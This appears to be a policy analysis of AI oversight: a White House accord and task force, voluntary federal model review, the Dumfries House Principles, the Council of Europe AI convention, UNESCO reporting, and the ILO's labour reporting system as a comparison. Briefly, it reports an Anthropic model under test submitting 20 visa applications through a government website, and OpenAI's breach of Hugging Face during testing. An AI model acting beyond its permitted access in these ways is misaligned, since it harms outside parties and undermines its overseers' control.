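Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other senior officials, including Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The group has 120 days to deliver recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027, just after the accord's last deadline.

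El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that, as of early October, nothing the government had released gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. Its members have since talked as though it should have one. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. This arrangement, so far only a suggestion, would let someone outside the company ask to see the audit, which the accord does not do.

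In October the group went further, telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it at once (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News) mentions no monitoring of compliance and no sanctions.

The case that prompted the demand shows how much oversight depends on companies disclosing incidents. An Anthropic model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department did not process any of them, and a department official said it had learned of them from Anthropic. Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A legal duty would give companies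 a reason to disclose the incidents they find, but it would help less with incidents they never detect.

### The case for starting with a pledge

Supporters can fairly say the accord was quick. Congress was deadlocked, and Duball quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, saying that technology had made the principles in an earlier congressional report obsolete. The six companies agreed to audits over lunch, with a date for hiring auditors just over nine weeks later.

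Another argument is that companies have expertise that outsiders lack. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. National Law Review argues more carefully that companies know things regulators don't, and that detailed technical rules could soon be out of date, whereas a duty to have working controls and independent tests might last. This is a good reason to let companies design their own controls, but a weaker one to let them choose who checks the results, since METR, an outsider, learned a great deal about Anthropic in eleven weeks.

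The accord also gives the companies a common starting point, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said it would not be the only thing they ever did. It changes little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had already promised to admit evaluators with "employee-like access". Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the accord's four layers don't seem to go much further than existing commitments. Companies such as xAI, which outside graders rate far lower on safety, will probably have to change more.

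The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks this could turn out to be the most important sentence in the accord. Amodei has argued that companies may need a government waiver from antitrust law before they can agree to slow down, and the accord might serve as one. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees a danger in the same sentence, and its *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The accord seems unlikely to protect the companies well in court, since it has no legal force.

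### The case for legal duties

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. Better auditing alone would not answer his objection, which is to the companies' incentives.

Amodei signed the accord and welcomed it, but he doesn't think it is enough. He argues that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If each of the six companies had a hypothetical 90% chance of keeping its promises, independently of the others, the chance that all six would do so would be only about 53%. Developers that never signed add to the risk.

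In his November essay Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
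- The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outrun its safeguards.

Under the accord, a company picks its own auditor. A licensed tester would also have to satisfy the government, and could lose its licence for careless work. Such a tester might still have missed the broken monitor, because testing a model may reveal nothing about the program that monitors it. An evaluator working inside the company for months would have had a better chance of finding the fault.

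Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with the law. Anthropic is trying out some of his proposal, but with a 14-day wait, much shorter than he wants the law to require. Anthropic would have to obey these rules too, and it might find them easier to meet than its rivals would because it already does part of what they require.

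Some critics doubt that the proposals would have much effect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of them but worries that any developer could game a required risk report, and cites Anthropic's two separate frameworks as a warning. Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

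Parts of the accord are already moving into law. Crowell & Moring cite mandatory safety audits in Illinois, new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that includes independent evaluation. The accord says it "may make sense" to codify its steps over time.

### A federal review with unpublished rules

The federal government can also examine models itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that Trump called off the signing of that draft after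 Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks telephoned him to object.

A developer first asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials decide with a classified benchmark that focuses on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The administration met leading AI companies on 4 August to discuss the rules, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. It reportedly finalised the framework that month but did not publish it.

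On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework publicly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive group Public Citizen. The signatories accept that security may justify withholding some passages, but argue that the public has a right to know the standards and that sharing rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

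If a company skipped the review, officials could see the model go on sale but might not know whether it was a covered model, because the process starts with the developer coming forward. The public would know even less, having seen neither the rules nor the benchmark. Officials could also misuse the process, for example by delaying a model for political reasons. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the two groups that led the letter, raised this danger before the signing in an interview for Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. The company would notice such abuse but might hesitate to complain about a government that can do it serious harm. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, which also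 signed the letter.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles, named after the Scottish house where he had first gathered the executives in September. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were among the companies that helped develop the principles, which are meant to offer values and limits for judging choices about AI, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that ran the discussions, says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

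Some are very broad, such as the view that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", which Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) includes in its summary. Others are more specific. For example, humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and a ceremonial sign-off does not count.

Even the definite principles would be hard to monitor. When a hospital refuses to treat a patient, the patient may see a doctor's signature on the letter without knowing whether the doctor thought about the case or just approved a program's recommendation. The doctor would know, but the principles come with no reporting duty and no enforcement, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), so neither would have a designated place to complain. It is also uncertain who would be in breach,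 because LaCasse calls the companies signatories, while Freedom Bunker says that they agreed to the principles but that none has formally signed.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to make their own commitments. He hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global AI agreement, which leaders would ratify at a summit in Manchester in November 2027.

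## Governments report on AI: the Council of Europe convention and the UNESCO recommendation

Governments have written one AI treaty, but it does not yet bind anyone. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a softer instrument that states do not ratify. Both texts provide for governments to report on what they have done about AI, but so far governments have reported only under the recommendation.

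### Four ratifications short

By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

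The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. If four more signatories, including three member states, all ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. The first reports would be due two years later, in spring 2029, by which time AI companies will probably have replaced today's models several times.

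The United States, home of most of the leading AI developers, signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it. Until it does, it will not have to report, even if the convention takes effect elsewhere. China did not take part in the drafting and could join only by invitation, with the consent of every party.

### What a party would have to report

Article 24 of the convention requires each party to report within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter", but does not set the interval between later reports (text circulated by the Council of the European Union as *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2024). The report must describe what the government has done to apply the convention to public bodies and private companies. It need not cover how any particular company behaved.

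The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the same governments that write them, so the process is peer review at most. The treaty does not require the Conference to send the reports to independent experts, publish them or issue a finding on each country. The Conference may propose ways to bring in outside expertise, but only to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body. It may also hold public hearings "where appropriate". No clause gives civil society a right to submit its own report.

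The Conference could add some of this itself, because it decides the format of the reports and the process for handling them. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect. The Council of Europe (2024) defines consensus in its explanatory notes to the treaty as a decision without sustained objection, so one government that kept objecting could keep independent reviewers out. According to the notes, non-governmental organisations can make the follow-up more effective. During the drafting, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

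The treaty sets no penalty for a late or misleading report. The Conference can identify problems and recommend how to interpret or apply the treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, although the drafters thought parties should take them into account in good faith. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The Conference may restrict a country's participation only in connection with something much more serious, such as the country losing its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles. A government can also leave the treaty with three to four months' notice.

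### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor whose software decides welfare claims. For all other private activity, each party must address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

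By October 2026, only three signatories had stated how they would deal with companies under the convention. Norway and the EU chose to apply its principles and obligations to companies, which the EU said it would do through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

The difference could matter a lot to a frontier developer. A party that applies the full obligations must have measures for documenting risks, monitoring for harm and, where appropriate, testing a system before its first use and after significant changes. It must also give people a way to complain to the authorities when AI violates their human rights. These duties concern risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, though one could argue that anything capable of killing many people threatens the right to life.

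"Other appropriate measures" may involve no new law, since they can include voluntary measures, according to the Council of Europe's notes. A government could therefore cite the Hiroshima code, under which companies report to the OECD, as its way of dealing with developers. The Conference would then be reading a government's account of company promises that nobody had verified.

A party may also amend its declaration at any time. Companies can likewise rewrite their safety frameworks, but the Council of Europe must notify the other governments of any new declaration, so a party that weakened its commitments would at least leave a record.

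### What stays out of the reports

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence. The security exemption is narrower. According to the Council of Europe's notes, it covers a dual-use system only where the system serves national security, and the convention still applies to ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake.

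Suppose a developer supplies the same model to a public hospital, a police force and an intelligence agency. The government's report should cover the rules for the hospital and the police. The report could leave out the agency, in which case readers would not know whether the agency had no safeguards, had good ones that it kept secret, or did not use AI.

A third exclusion probably matters more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It doesn't define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that only the developer's staff can use. Some of the most serious known incidents happened during testing, including OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether such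 testing threatens human rights.

### National oversight bodies

Article 26 of the convention comes closest to creating inspectors. It requires each party to set up or designate at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and money it needs. A body with the right to enter a developer's offices and search its logs could find things that no government report would contain.

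However, the treaty does not require that particular right and lets each party choose which powers to grant. A party may assign oversight to an existing body, such as a data protection authority. The drafters also accepted oversight units inside government departments that assess or supervise AI, provided they keep enough distance from the people they oversee. Such a unit could find it awkward to criticise a developer whose growth its own minister was promoting. Article 24 does not expressly require a government to pass on what the oversight body found at any company.

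### UNESCO asks for reports without a treaty

A UNESCO recommendation sets out principles and "invites" states to take whatever legal or other steps are needed, according to *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, a UNESCO working document from the drafting of its AI recommendation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, counts 194 member states committed to the AI recommendation's principles. They include China, which has not signed the European treaty.

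UNESCO member states still have to report on what they did to follow the recommendation, according to a brochure on Unesco.nl, the Dutch UNESCO commission's website. This makes the recommendation more like the convention than their legal status suggests. A state that ignores the convention once it is in force breaks international law, but under either text the immediate consequence of a poor report is that other governments may notice.

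There appears to be no public count of how many states have reported on the AI recommendation. UNESCO's recommendation on open science, adopted at the same 2021 conference, gives a rough idea of the likely response. Seventy-seven countries reported on it, about 40% of the membership. UNESCO merged their answers into a single report for its Executive Board and General Conference, according to Current Awareness Portal's *ユネスコ、「オープンサイエンスに関する勧告」を受けた、加盟国の取組状況をまとめた初の統合報告書を公開* (2025). Both bodies represent governments. A merged report can show trends across many countries, but it is a poor way to question any one country about a doubtful answer.

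### Readiness assessments

UNESCO separately runs the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which examines how prepared a country is to govern and use AI. It covers law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. In November 2025 UNESCO (2025) said the method was in use in more than 70 countries, including those with unfinished assessments.

Each assessment involves a national consultation with AI experts, data scientists and others, so outsiders have a better chance of being heard than in a government's own report. UNESCO then works with the government on policy recommendations. It says that it publishes the reports and that countries discussed them in a "global peer review" at its 2025 forum on AI ethics. Its online observatory was to host every participating country's results, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence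 (AI) 2024* (2024).

Some of the findings are openly critical. In Senegal, farming tools and environmental models trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside. Chile's ministries had trouble coordinating data sharing, and the country had no policy on AI and the environment. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44% in cities, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. Indonesia spent only 0.2% of its national income on research and development.

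A government might not have volunteered these facts, which help in deciding where to spend money but have little to do with whether a frontier model is safe. The programme is mainly a form of aid, funded by Japan, the European Commission and the Patrick McGovern Foundation, a charity. The projects Japan funds concentrate on Africa and small island states, which have few if any frontier developers to examine.

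UNESCO also has a project on companies, separate from the reporting by states. It is meant to help companies assess themselves and to help investors compare them. In March 2026 UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation published a 94-page report on corporate AI governance, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance* (2026). Of the companies covered, 31% claimed to have AI training programmes for staff, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage, as Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* notes.

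### Germany in both systems

Germany sent UNESCO its first report on the AI recommendation in February 2025. The federal government and the 16 states agreed on answers to a questionnaire. Specialists helped write the report rather than review it.

Suppose the hypothetical developer with the broken monitor were based in Munich. Several of the questionnaire's 44 questions were about subjects close to the developer's business.

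| UNESCO asked about | Germany's answer | What it would reveal about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding laws that mention AI | Yes, above all the EU's AI Act | Which law applies to it |
| Ways to monitor and remedy harm from AI | The AI Act provides them, and general liability law applies | Not whether anyone had used them |
| The number of AI companies | Hard to define, but 20% of companies used AI in 2024 | Nothing, because the figure counts users of AI |
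| The number of data centres | No reliable official figure, and outside estimates of about 2,000 and 3,000 | Not whether it runs one, or how large it is |
| Private investment | Roughly €2 billion to €3 billion of venture capital for AI start-ups in 2023 | At most, that its funding is somewhere in the total |

None of the questions covered which companies were building the most capable models, what tests they ran or what incidents they had reported. Germany could have answered every question fully and honestly without naming the developer. The data centre answer suggests that a government can also lack the information it would need to report.

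Germany has not done a readiness assessment. It told UNESCO that it had used neither that method nor UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, and that it was not interested in doing so with UNESCO's staff. Instead, it had commissioned an academic study of AI ethics in five policy fields soon after UNESCO adopted the recommendation. The study may well have been a sensible use of money for a rich country with many researchers, but Germany's case shows that a state can decline the more searching of UNESCO's two exercises.

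Germany would not report under the convention. No EU country has signed separately, so the report would come from the EU. The EU would presumably describe the AI Act and the work of the AI Office. If the AI Office had discovered the six weeks of broken monitoring, the EU could mention it, but Article 24 would not oblige it to. Anything Europe learned about the developer would come through the AI Act, which was already law when the EU ratified the convention.

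The convention may therefore change very little in the EU. Its drafters let parties "adopt or maintain" measures so that existing laws could be enough. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about this kind of easy compliance. The convention could have a larger effect in Britain, where Google DeepMind is based. Britain has signed the convention but has not ratified it or declared how it would treat companies.

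### Flexibility and its critics

The drafters asked for so little partly because, according to the Council of Europe's notes, legal systems differ widely and public bodies and companies use AI in a very wide range of settings. Every party also already has courts and other human rights bodies, and the convention was meant to make existing rights work for AI without creating new ones. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, called the freedom to fit measures to national institutions crucial for effective implementation and lasting results, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

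The strongest objection came from a committee of the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which welcomed the draft treaty but regretted that it did not cover companies to the same extent as public bodies. The committee wanted the Assembly to call on all member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratify. In their notes, the drafters hoped only that governments which start with other measures would develop their approach over time. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova links the treaty's coverage of public authorities and companies to its negotiation within the Council of Europe. The organisation deals mainly with how states treat people, and companies building frontier models do not fit easily into that tradition.

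More than two years after the Council of Europe convention opened for signature, only one party has ratified it, and that party already had a stricter law. The convention's light obligations should make it easy to join, but ratification is often slow for reasons unrelated to a treaty's content. North Macedonia, for example, still plans to analyse its laws and bring them into line before it ratifies.

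Flexibility is also much easier to justify in the rules than in the reporting. Differences between legal systems are a good reason to let Norway and Ukraine regulate companies differently, but not to keep independent experts from reading both countries' reports or to stop a Norwegian union or a Ukrainian privacy group from sending the Conference a reply. The International Labour Organization has long managed both expert review and such replies with a far more varied membership. If the convention takes effect, the Conference will have twelve months to decide whether to include something similar in its rules.

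## The International Labour Organization: government reports, independent experts and union comments

The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves open whether independent experts will read governments' reports and whether outsiders can comment on them. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency founded in 1919, has long provided for both. Delegates from governments, employers and workers take part in its annual conference, and all three groups help check whether its 187 member states comply with the labour standards they have ratified.

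At first the full conference examined every report. As ratifications multiplied, it no longer had time to do this, and in 1926 it handed the work to two committees. The Committee of Experts reads the reports each winter, and a committee of conference delegates questions selected governments the following June. The experts' latest annual report, *Application of International Labour Standards 2026*, covers the cycle that ended in December 2025.

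### What governments have to report

Under Article 22 of the ILO constitution, a government reports regularly on each convention it has ratified. Reports are due every three years for the conventions the ILO ranks highest, such as those on forced labour and child labour, and every six years for most others. The first report after ratification must be detailed. Later ones can usually be shorter, but they must cover new laws, answer the experts' earlier questions and show how the convention works in practice, for example through court rulings and inspection results.

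Article 19 also applies to governments that have not ratified a convention. When the conference adopts a new convention, every member state has to put it before the body that could make it law, usually parliament, even if the government recommends against ratifying. The ILO's executive council, the Governing Body, also picks subjects on which it asks all members to report, whether or not they have ratified the conventions concerned. The experts use these reports to write a General Survey. For the surveys due in 2027 to 2029, governments will have to say how far they intend to apply certain conventions and what is preventing or delaying ratification, according to the ILO's *Normative Webinar* (2026). The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, places no obligations on governments that don't join it.

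The ILO has no workplace inspectors of its own but expects states to have them. Convention 81, adopted in 1947, requires the states that ratify it to maintain a labour inspectorate whose officers may enter workplaces without warning. Evidence from these inspections can therefore reach the experts in Geneva, but only after a government has compiled it. The inspectors' job is also changing. ILO (2026) lists subcontracting, labour agencies and digital management tools among the developments reshaping how labour law applies, and argues that the real difficulty is getting workplaces to follow the law.

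### Unions and employers answer the report

Suppose a government accurately reports that its law lets inspectors arrive unannounced, and encloses the law. In practice, the inspectorate phones factory owners the day before a visit, and the owners have the fire exits cleared that afternoon. The experts could read the report closely without suspecting this, but the workers who cleared the exits would know.

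Article 23 lets those workers comment through their unions. A government must send copies of its reports to the representative organisations of employers and workers in its country. A union can send its comments to the government, or write directly to the ILO's staff, who forward the comments to the government so that it can reply before the experts consider them. According to the Committee of Experts, unions and employers' bodies sent 898 comments in the latest cycle, 744 of them from workers' organisations. Of the 856 comments on ratified conventions, 622 went straight to the ILO, and governments passed on the other 234 with their reports. The ILO would presumably have received far fewer comments if it had accepted them only through governments.

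In a year when a report is due, comments have to arrive by 1 September. If they come later and the government hasn't replied, the experts normally wait. They make exceptions for urgent, well-supported allegations, such as threats to life or basic human rights, or harm that delay would make irreversible. They may also take up serious comments in a year when the government owes no report. Without that option, a union with a new grievance could wait almost six years for anyone to look at it.

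A union's comment is a claim by an interested party, and the experts can't visit the factory to check who is right. They can ask the government for relevant figures, such as the share of inspections made without warning. The larger weakness is that the method depends on unions being free to complain. If the government controls the unions, the one that receives a copy of the report may be very unlikely to object to it.

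### What the experts do with it

The Committee of Experts has 20 members, each from a different country and most of them judges or law professors. The Governing Body appoints them in a personal capacity for three-year terms, up to 15 years in total. Each member leads on a group of conventions and presents draft conclusions to the others. The committee adopts its comments by consensus. To protect their independence, the members refuse to discuss specific cases with individual governments, but they hold a yearly briefing open to all governments.

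The experts can raise a matter with a government through a direct request or an observation. A direct request usually raises a technical point or asks for missing information. It goes to the government and does not appear in the experts' annual report, though anyone can find it in the ILO's online database. An observation deals with a more serious or long-standing failure, and the experts print it in the annual report, which goes to the conference. In the case of the telephoned warnings, they might begin with a direct request for the number of unannounced visits, and could move to an observation after several years of vague answers.

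In the latest cycle the experts made 1,025 direct requests and 613 observations. In 228 other cases they read a government's report and had nothing to add.

Employers' representatives told the conference committee in June 2025 that they would like to abolish direct requests and have ILO staff ask for clarification instead. They doubted that the line between the two forms of comment was clear. They also took the number of comments as evidence of widespread non-compliance, which they blamed on governments ratifying conventions without working out whether they could apply them. Workers' representatives defended direct requests as a legitimate part of the dialogue with governments. The employers may be right about careless ratification, but if staff asked the questions, they would no longer come from experts chosen for their independence. Several governments made a more modest request for shorter,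 more practical comments.

The experts' opinions are not binding. The committee says their persuasive value comes from its impartiality, experience and expertise, and courts and legislatures have adopted some of its views.

### The June questioning

The conference committee consists of delegates from governments, employers and workers, so a government answers to interested outsiders as well as its peers. The committee first debates the experts' general findings and the General Survey, then takes up governments that have seriously failed to report, and finally considers a list of individual cases. A government on the list can explain itself, report what it has done since the experts wrote, or ask for help. The committee adopts conclusions on each case and may invite the country to accept a visit from the ILO.

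In June 2025 the list had 24 cases, about one for every 25 of the 613 observations in the experts' latest report, so the choice of cases matters. The employers' and workers' groups negotiate most of the list. The experts have some influence because they can mark a case with a special footnote asking the government to give the conference full details. When deciding whether to add one, they weigh how serious, persistent and urgent the problem is and how the government has responded. They say they use the footnote sparingly, and for June 2026 they marked only three cases: forced labour in Eritrea, child labour in Mali and freedom of association in Russia.

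Ten of the 24 cases in 2025 concerned the two main conventions on union rights and collective bargaining. No G7 country was on the list. Neither fact proves bias, since violations of union rights can be severe and G7 governments may well have better records. But two groups that bargain over a list are likely to trade cases, so neither a government left off the list nor its critics can be sure whether its record or the bargaining kept it off. Because the experts publish their observations before the delegates choose cases, readers can see which ones the delegates passed over.

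### Representations, complaints and Article 33

The ILO can also act outside the regular schedule. Under Article 24, a union or an employers' organisation can file a representation alleging that a state has failed to apply a convention it ratified. A small committee with government, employer and worker members examines it. The ILO's *The role of technology in shaping treaty-making practice* describes a separate procedure for complaints about freedom of association, which applies even to countries that have not ratified the relevant conventions.

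Article 26 allows a more formal complaint, which can come from another state that has ratified the same convention, a conference delegate or the Governing Body itself. It can lead to a commission of inquiry, which takes evidence and makes recommendations and is the closest ILO procedure to an investigation. But a complaint that workers' delegates filed about Bangladesh in 2019 had still not led to a commission at the end of 2025. The Governing Body has instead been following the government's progress on a road map of reforms, which the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) covers. This could be a sensible way to get reforms without years of legal argument, or a way for a government to put off an inquiry it would probably lose.

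If a state ignores a commission's recommendations, Article 33 lets the Governing Body propose whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient" to secure compliance. The conference has used this power only three times in more than a century, against Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar again in 2025. The ILO cannot impose fines, but the conference can ask governments, employers, unions and other international organisations to review their dealings with the country.

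### Belarus since 2003

The Belarus case has been through nearly every stage of the system. In 2003 workers' delegates complained that the government was interfering with independent trade unions. A commission of inquiry reported the following year and made 12 recommendations, which the government largely failed to carry out. The European Union withdrew trade preferences from Belarus in 2007, relying on the ILO's findings.

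The experts and the conference committee repeatedly reviewed the case, and conditions in Belarus eventually got much worse. In 2022 the authorities jailed union leaders and the Supreme Court dissolved the main independent unions. The conference invoked Article 33 in June 2023, and its committee took up the case again in June 2025. That December the experts listed Belarus among the governments that had left all or most of their outstanding comments unanswered, and asked it for a full reply on freedom of association before its next report was normally due.

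The ILO identified the violation in Belarus early, published its findings and followed them up for more than twenty years, but the government still crushed the unions. Menashe notes in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced* that people often consider the ILO "especially toothless", and that enforcement in practice falls to other actors, including national bodies and multinational companies. In Belarus, the heaviest penalty came from the European Union, with the ILO supplying the evidence. That penalty also failed, which suggests that a government determined to keep control of its unions may accept a heavy penalty to do so.

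### What counts as progress

The experts also record improvements. They express "satisfaction" when a government has changed its law or practice after their comments and they consider the particular issue settled. They note a measure, such as a bill before parliament, a new policy or a court ruling, "with interest" when they expect it to lead to further progress.

In the latest cycle the experts recorded 25 cases of satisfaction in 24 countries and 199 cases of interest in 114 countries. They have recorded 3,288 cases of satisfaction since they began listing them in 1964, an average of a little over 50 a year, so the latest figure is well below average. Governments may be making fewer changes, or the experts may have become stricter about what they count as satisfaction, and it isn't possible to tell which from the count alone.

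The experts warn that neither label means a country complies with the whole convention. For example, the conference committee examined Uzbekistan over labour inspection in June 2025. Six months later, the experts noted with interest its measures under both inspection conventions and recorded satisfaction on a point about discrimination at work. The same report also listed Uzbekistan among the governments that had failed to answer all or most of the experts' outstanding comments, so someone could quote it accurately to either praise or condemn the country.

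A case of satisfaction also does not prove that the experts' comments caused the change that followed them. The government might have made it anyway because of an election, a strike or a trade negotiation. Estimating the effect of the reviews requires comparing many countries over time.

### Does the reporting change behaviour?

Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg (2021), in *Compliance without coercion*, find that the ILO's public reporting on whether states comply is associated with greater respect for labour rights afterwards. They argue that such reporting should lead states to correct violations. Others, including Downs and colleagues, hold that states need the threat of enforcement to honour demanding commitments. Koliev and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic analysis of compliance reporting by international organisations, a prominent alternative to enforcement.

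The effect of ILO criticism is hard to measure because the ILO does not criticise countries at random. A country's record on labour rights, scored from 0 to 10, might usually move between 4 and 6. If the ILO criticises the country in a bad year, when it scores 4, it will probably score closer to 5 the next year even if its government ignores the criticism. A researcher who compared only the years before and after would credit the ILO with the recovery. The same comparison can also understate the effect of criticism. A country where a new regime is dismantling the unions will attract criticism and then keep getting worse, so the criticism will seem useless even if it slowed the decline.

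Comparing each country with its own past removes some lasting differences between countries, such as legal tradition. Researchers can also adjust for changes in wealth or government, but they can't adjust for conditions that nobody has measured. The ILO chooses which countries to criticise, so the strength of Koliev and colleagues' finding depends on how well they separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of the events that prompted it.

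Selection is somewhat less of a problem in research on the UN Convention against Torture. Every party to the treaty must report periodically, and the UN's Committee against Torture reviews the governments that do, whether their records are good or bad, so the reviewers have less say over whom they examine. But governments still influence who gets reviewed, because many report late or not at all, and those already planning reforms may be readier to report. In a simple comparison of states that reported with states that didn't, the effect of willingness to reform could therefore look like the effect of the review.

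When states drafted the treaty, some wanted a committee with wide powers because "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful", while others resisted. The treaty kept a form of self-policing in which states report to the committee. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) used data on these reports and linked the process to less widespread torture and ill-treatment.

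They also examined how a meeting in Geneva could affect what happens in a police cell, tracing information from the review to the press, national legislatures and civil society groups, which submit their own reports. This is the more persuasive part of the argument because it gives a plausible mechanism for the effect. A government that doesn't care what the committee thinks may still dislike reading the committee's conclusions in a newspaper or hearing an opposition member quote them in parliament. If reviews work this way, they should have the least effect where there is no free press or opposition. Belarus fits this expectation, although one country can't confirm it.

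In separate work on the UN convention on women's rights, the two scholars again disputed the common view that self-reporting is useless. Together, the studies make it hard to argue that reviews without penalties have no effect. It is less clear from them how much effect any one review has, and all of them concern governments, which answer to parliaments and voters. A company's shareholders and customers may or may not react in the same way.

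### Late reports and a heavy workload

Even a well-established reporting duty produces many gaps. The experts' figures for the last two cycles are as follows.

| | 2024 cycle | 2025 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Reports due | 1,909 | 1,913 |
| Received by the 1 September deadline | 809 (42.4%) | 1,050 (54.9%) |
| Received by the end of the experts' session | 1,405 (73.6%) | 1,417 (74.1%) |
| First reports received, out of those due | 43 of 81 | 55 of 87 |
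| Comments from workers' organisations | 607 | 744 |
| Comments from employers' organisations | 179 | 154 |

The main improvement was that more reports arrived on time. The share that eventually arrived barely changed, and about a quarter never came. When a report is late, the experts may have to put off reading it until another session, and the unions then wait longer for an answer.

Some governments have trouble writing the reports. Ten countries, including Iraq, Kenya and Vanuatu, had owed a first report on at least one convention for two years or more. Specialists from the ILO and its training centre in Turin helped more than 45 countries to prepare reports. With the ILO's help, Syria sent more than 40 overdue reports after a backlog of about a decade. This supports Chayes and Chayes, who expected many failures to come from lack of capacity. Lack of capacity doesn't explain every failure,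 since Canada and the United States were among the countries that failed to answer all or most of the experts' outstanding comments.

If a government's first report is three years late, the experts can warn it that they will review the country using whatever information is publicly available. They gave seven governments this warning in the latest cycle. The warning is a partial remedy for missing reports. It gives governments more reason to report, because those that stay silent lose the chance to present their side.

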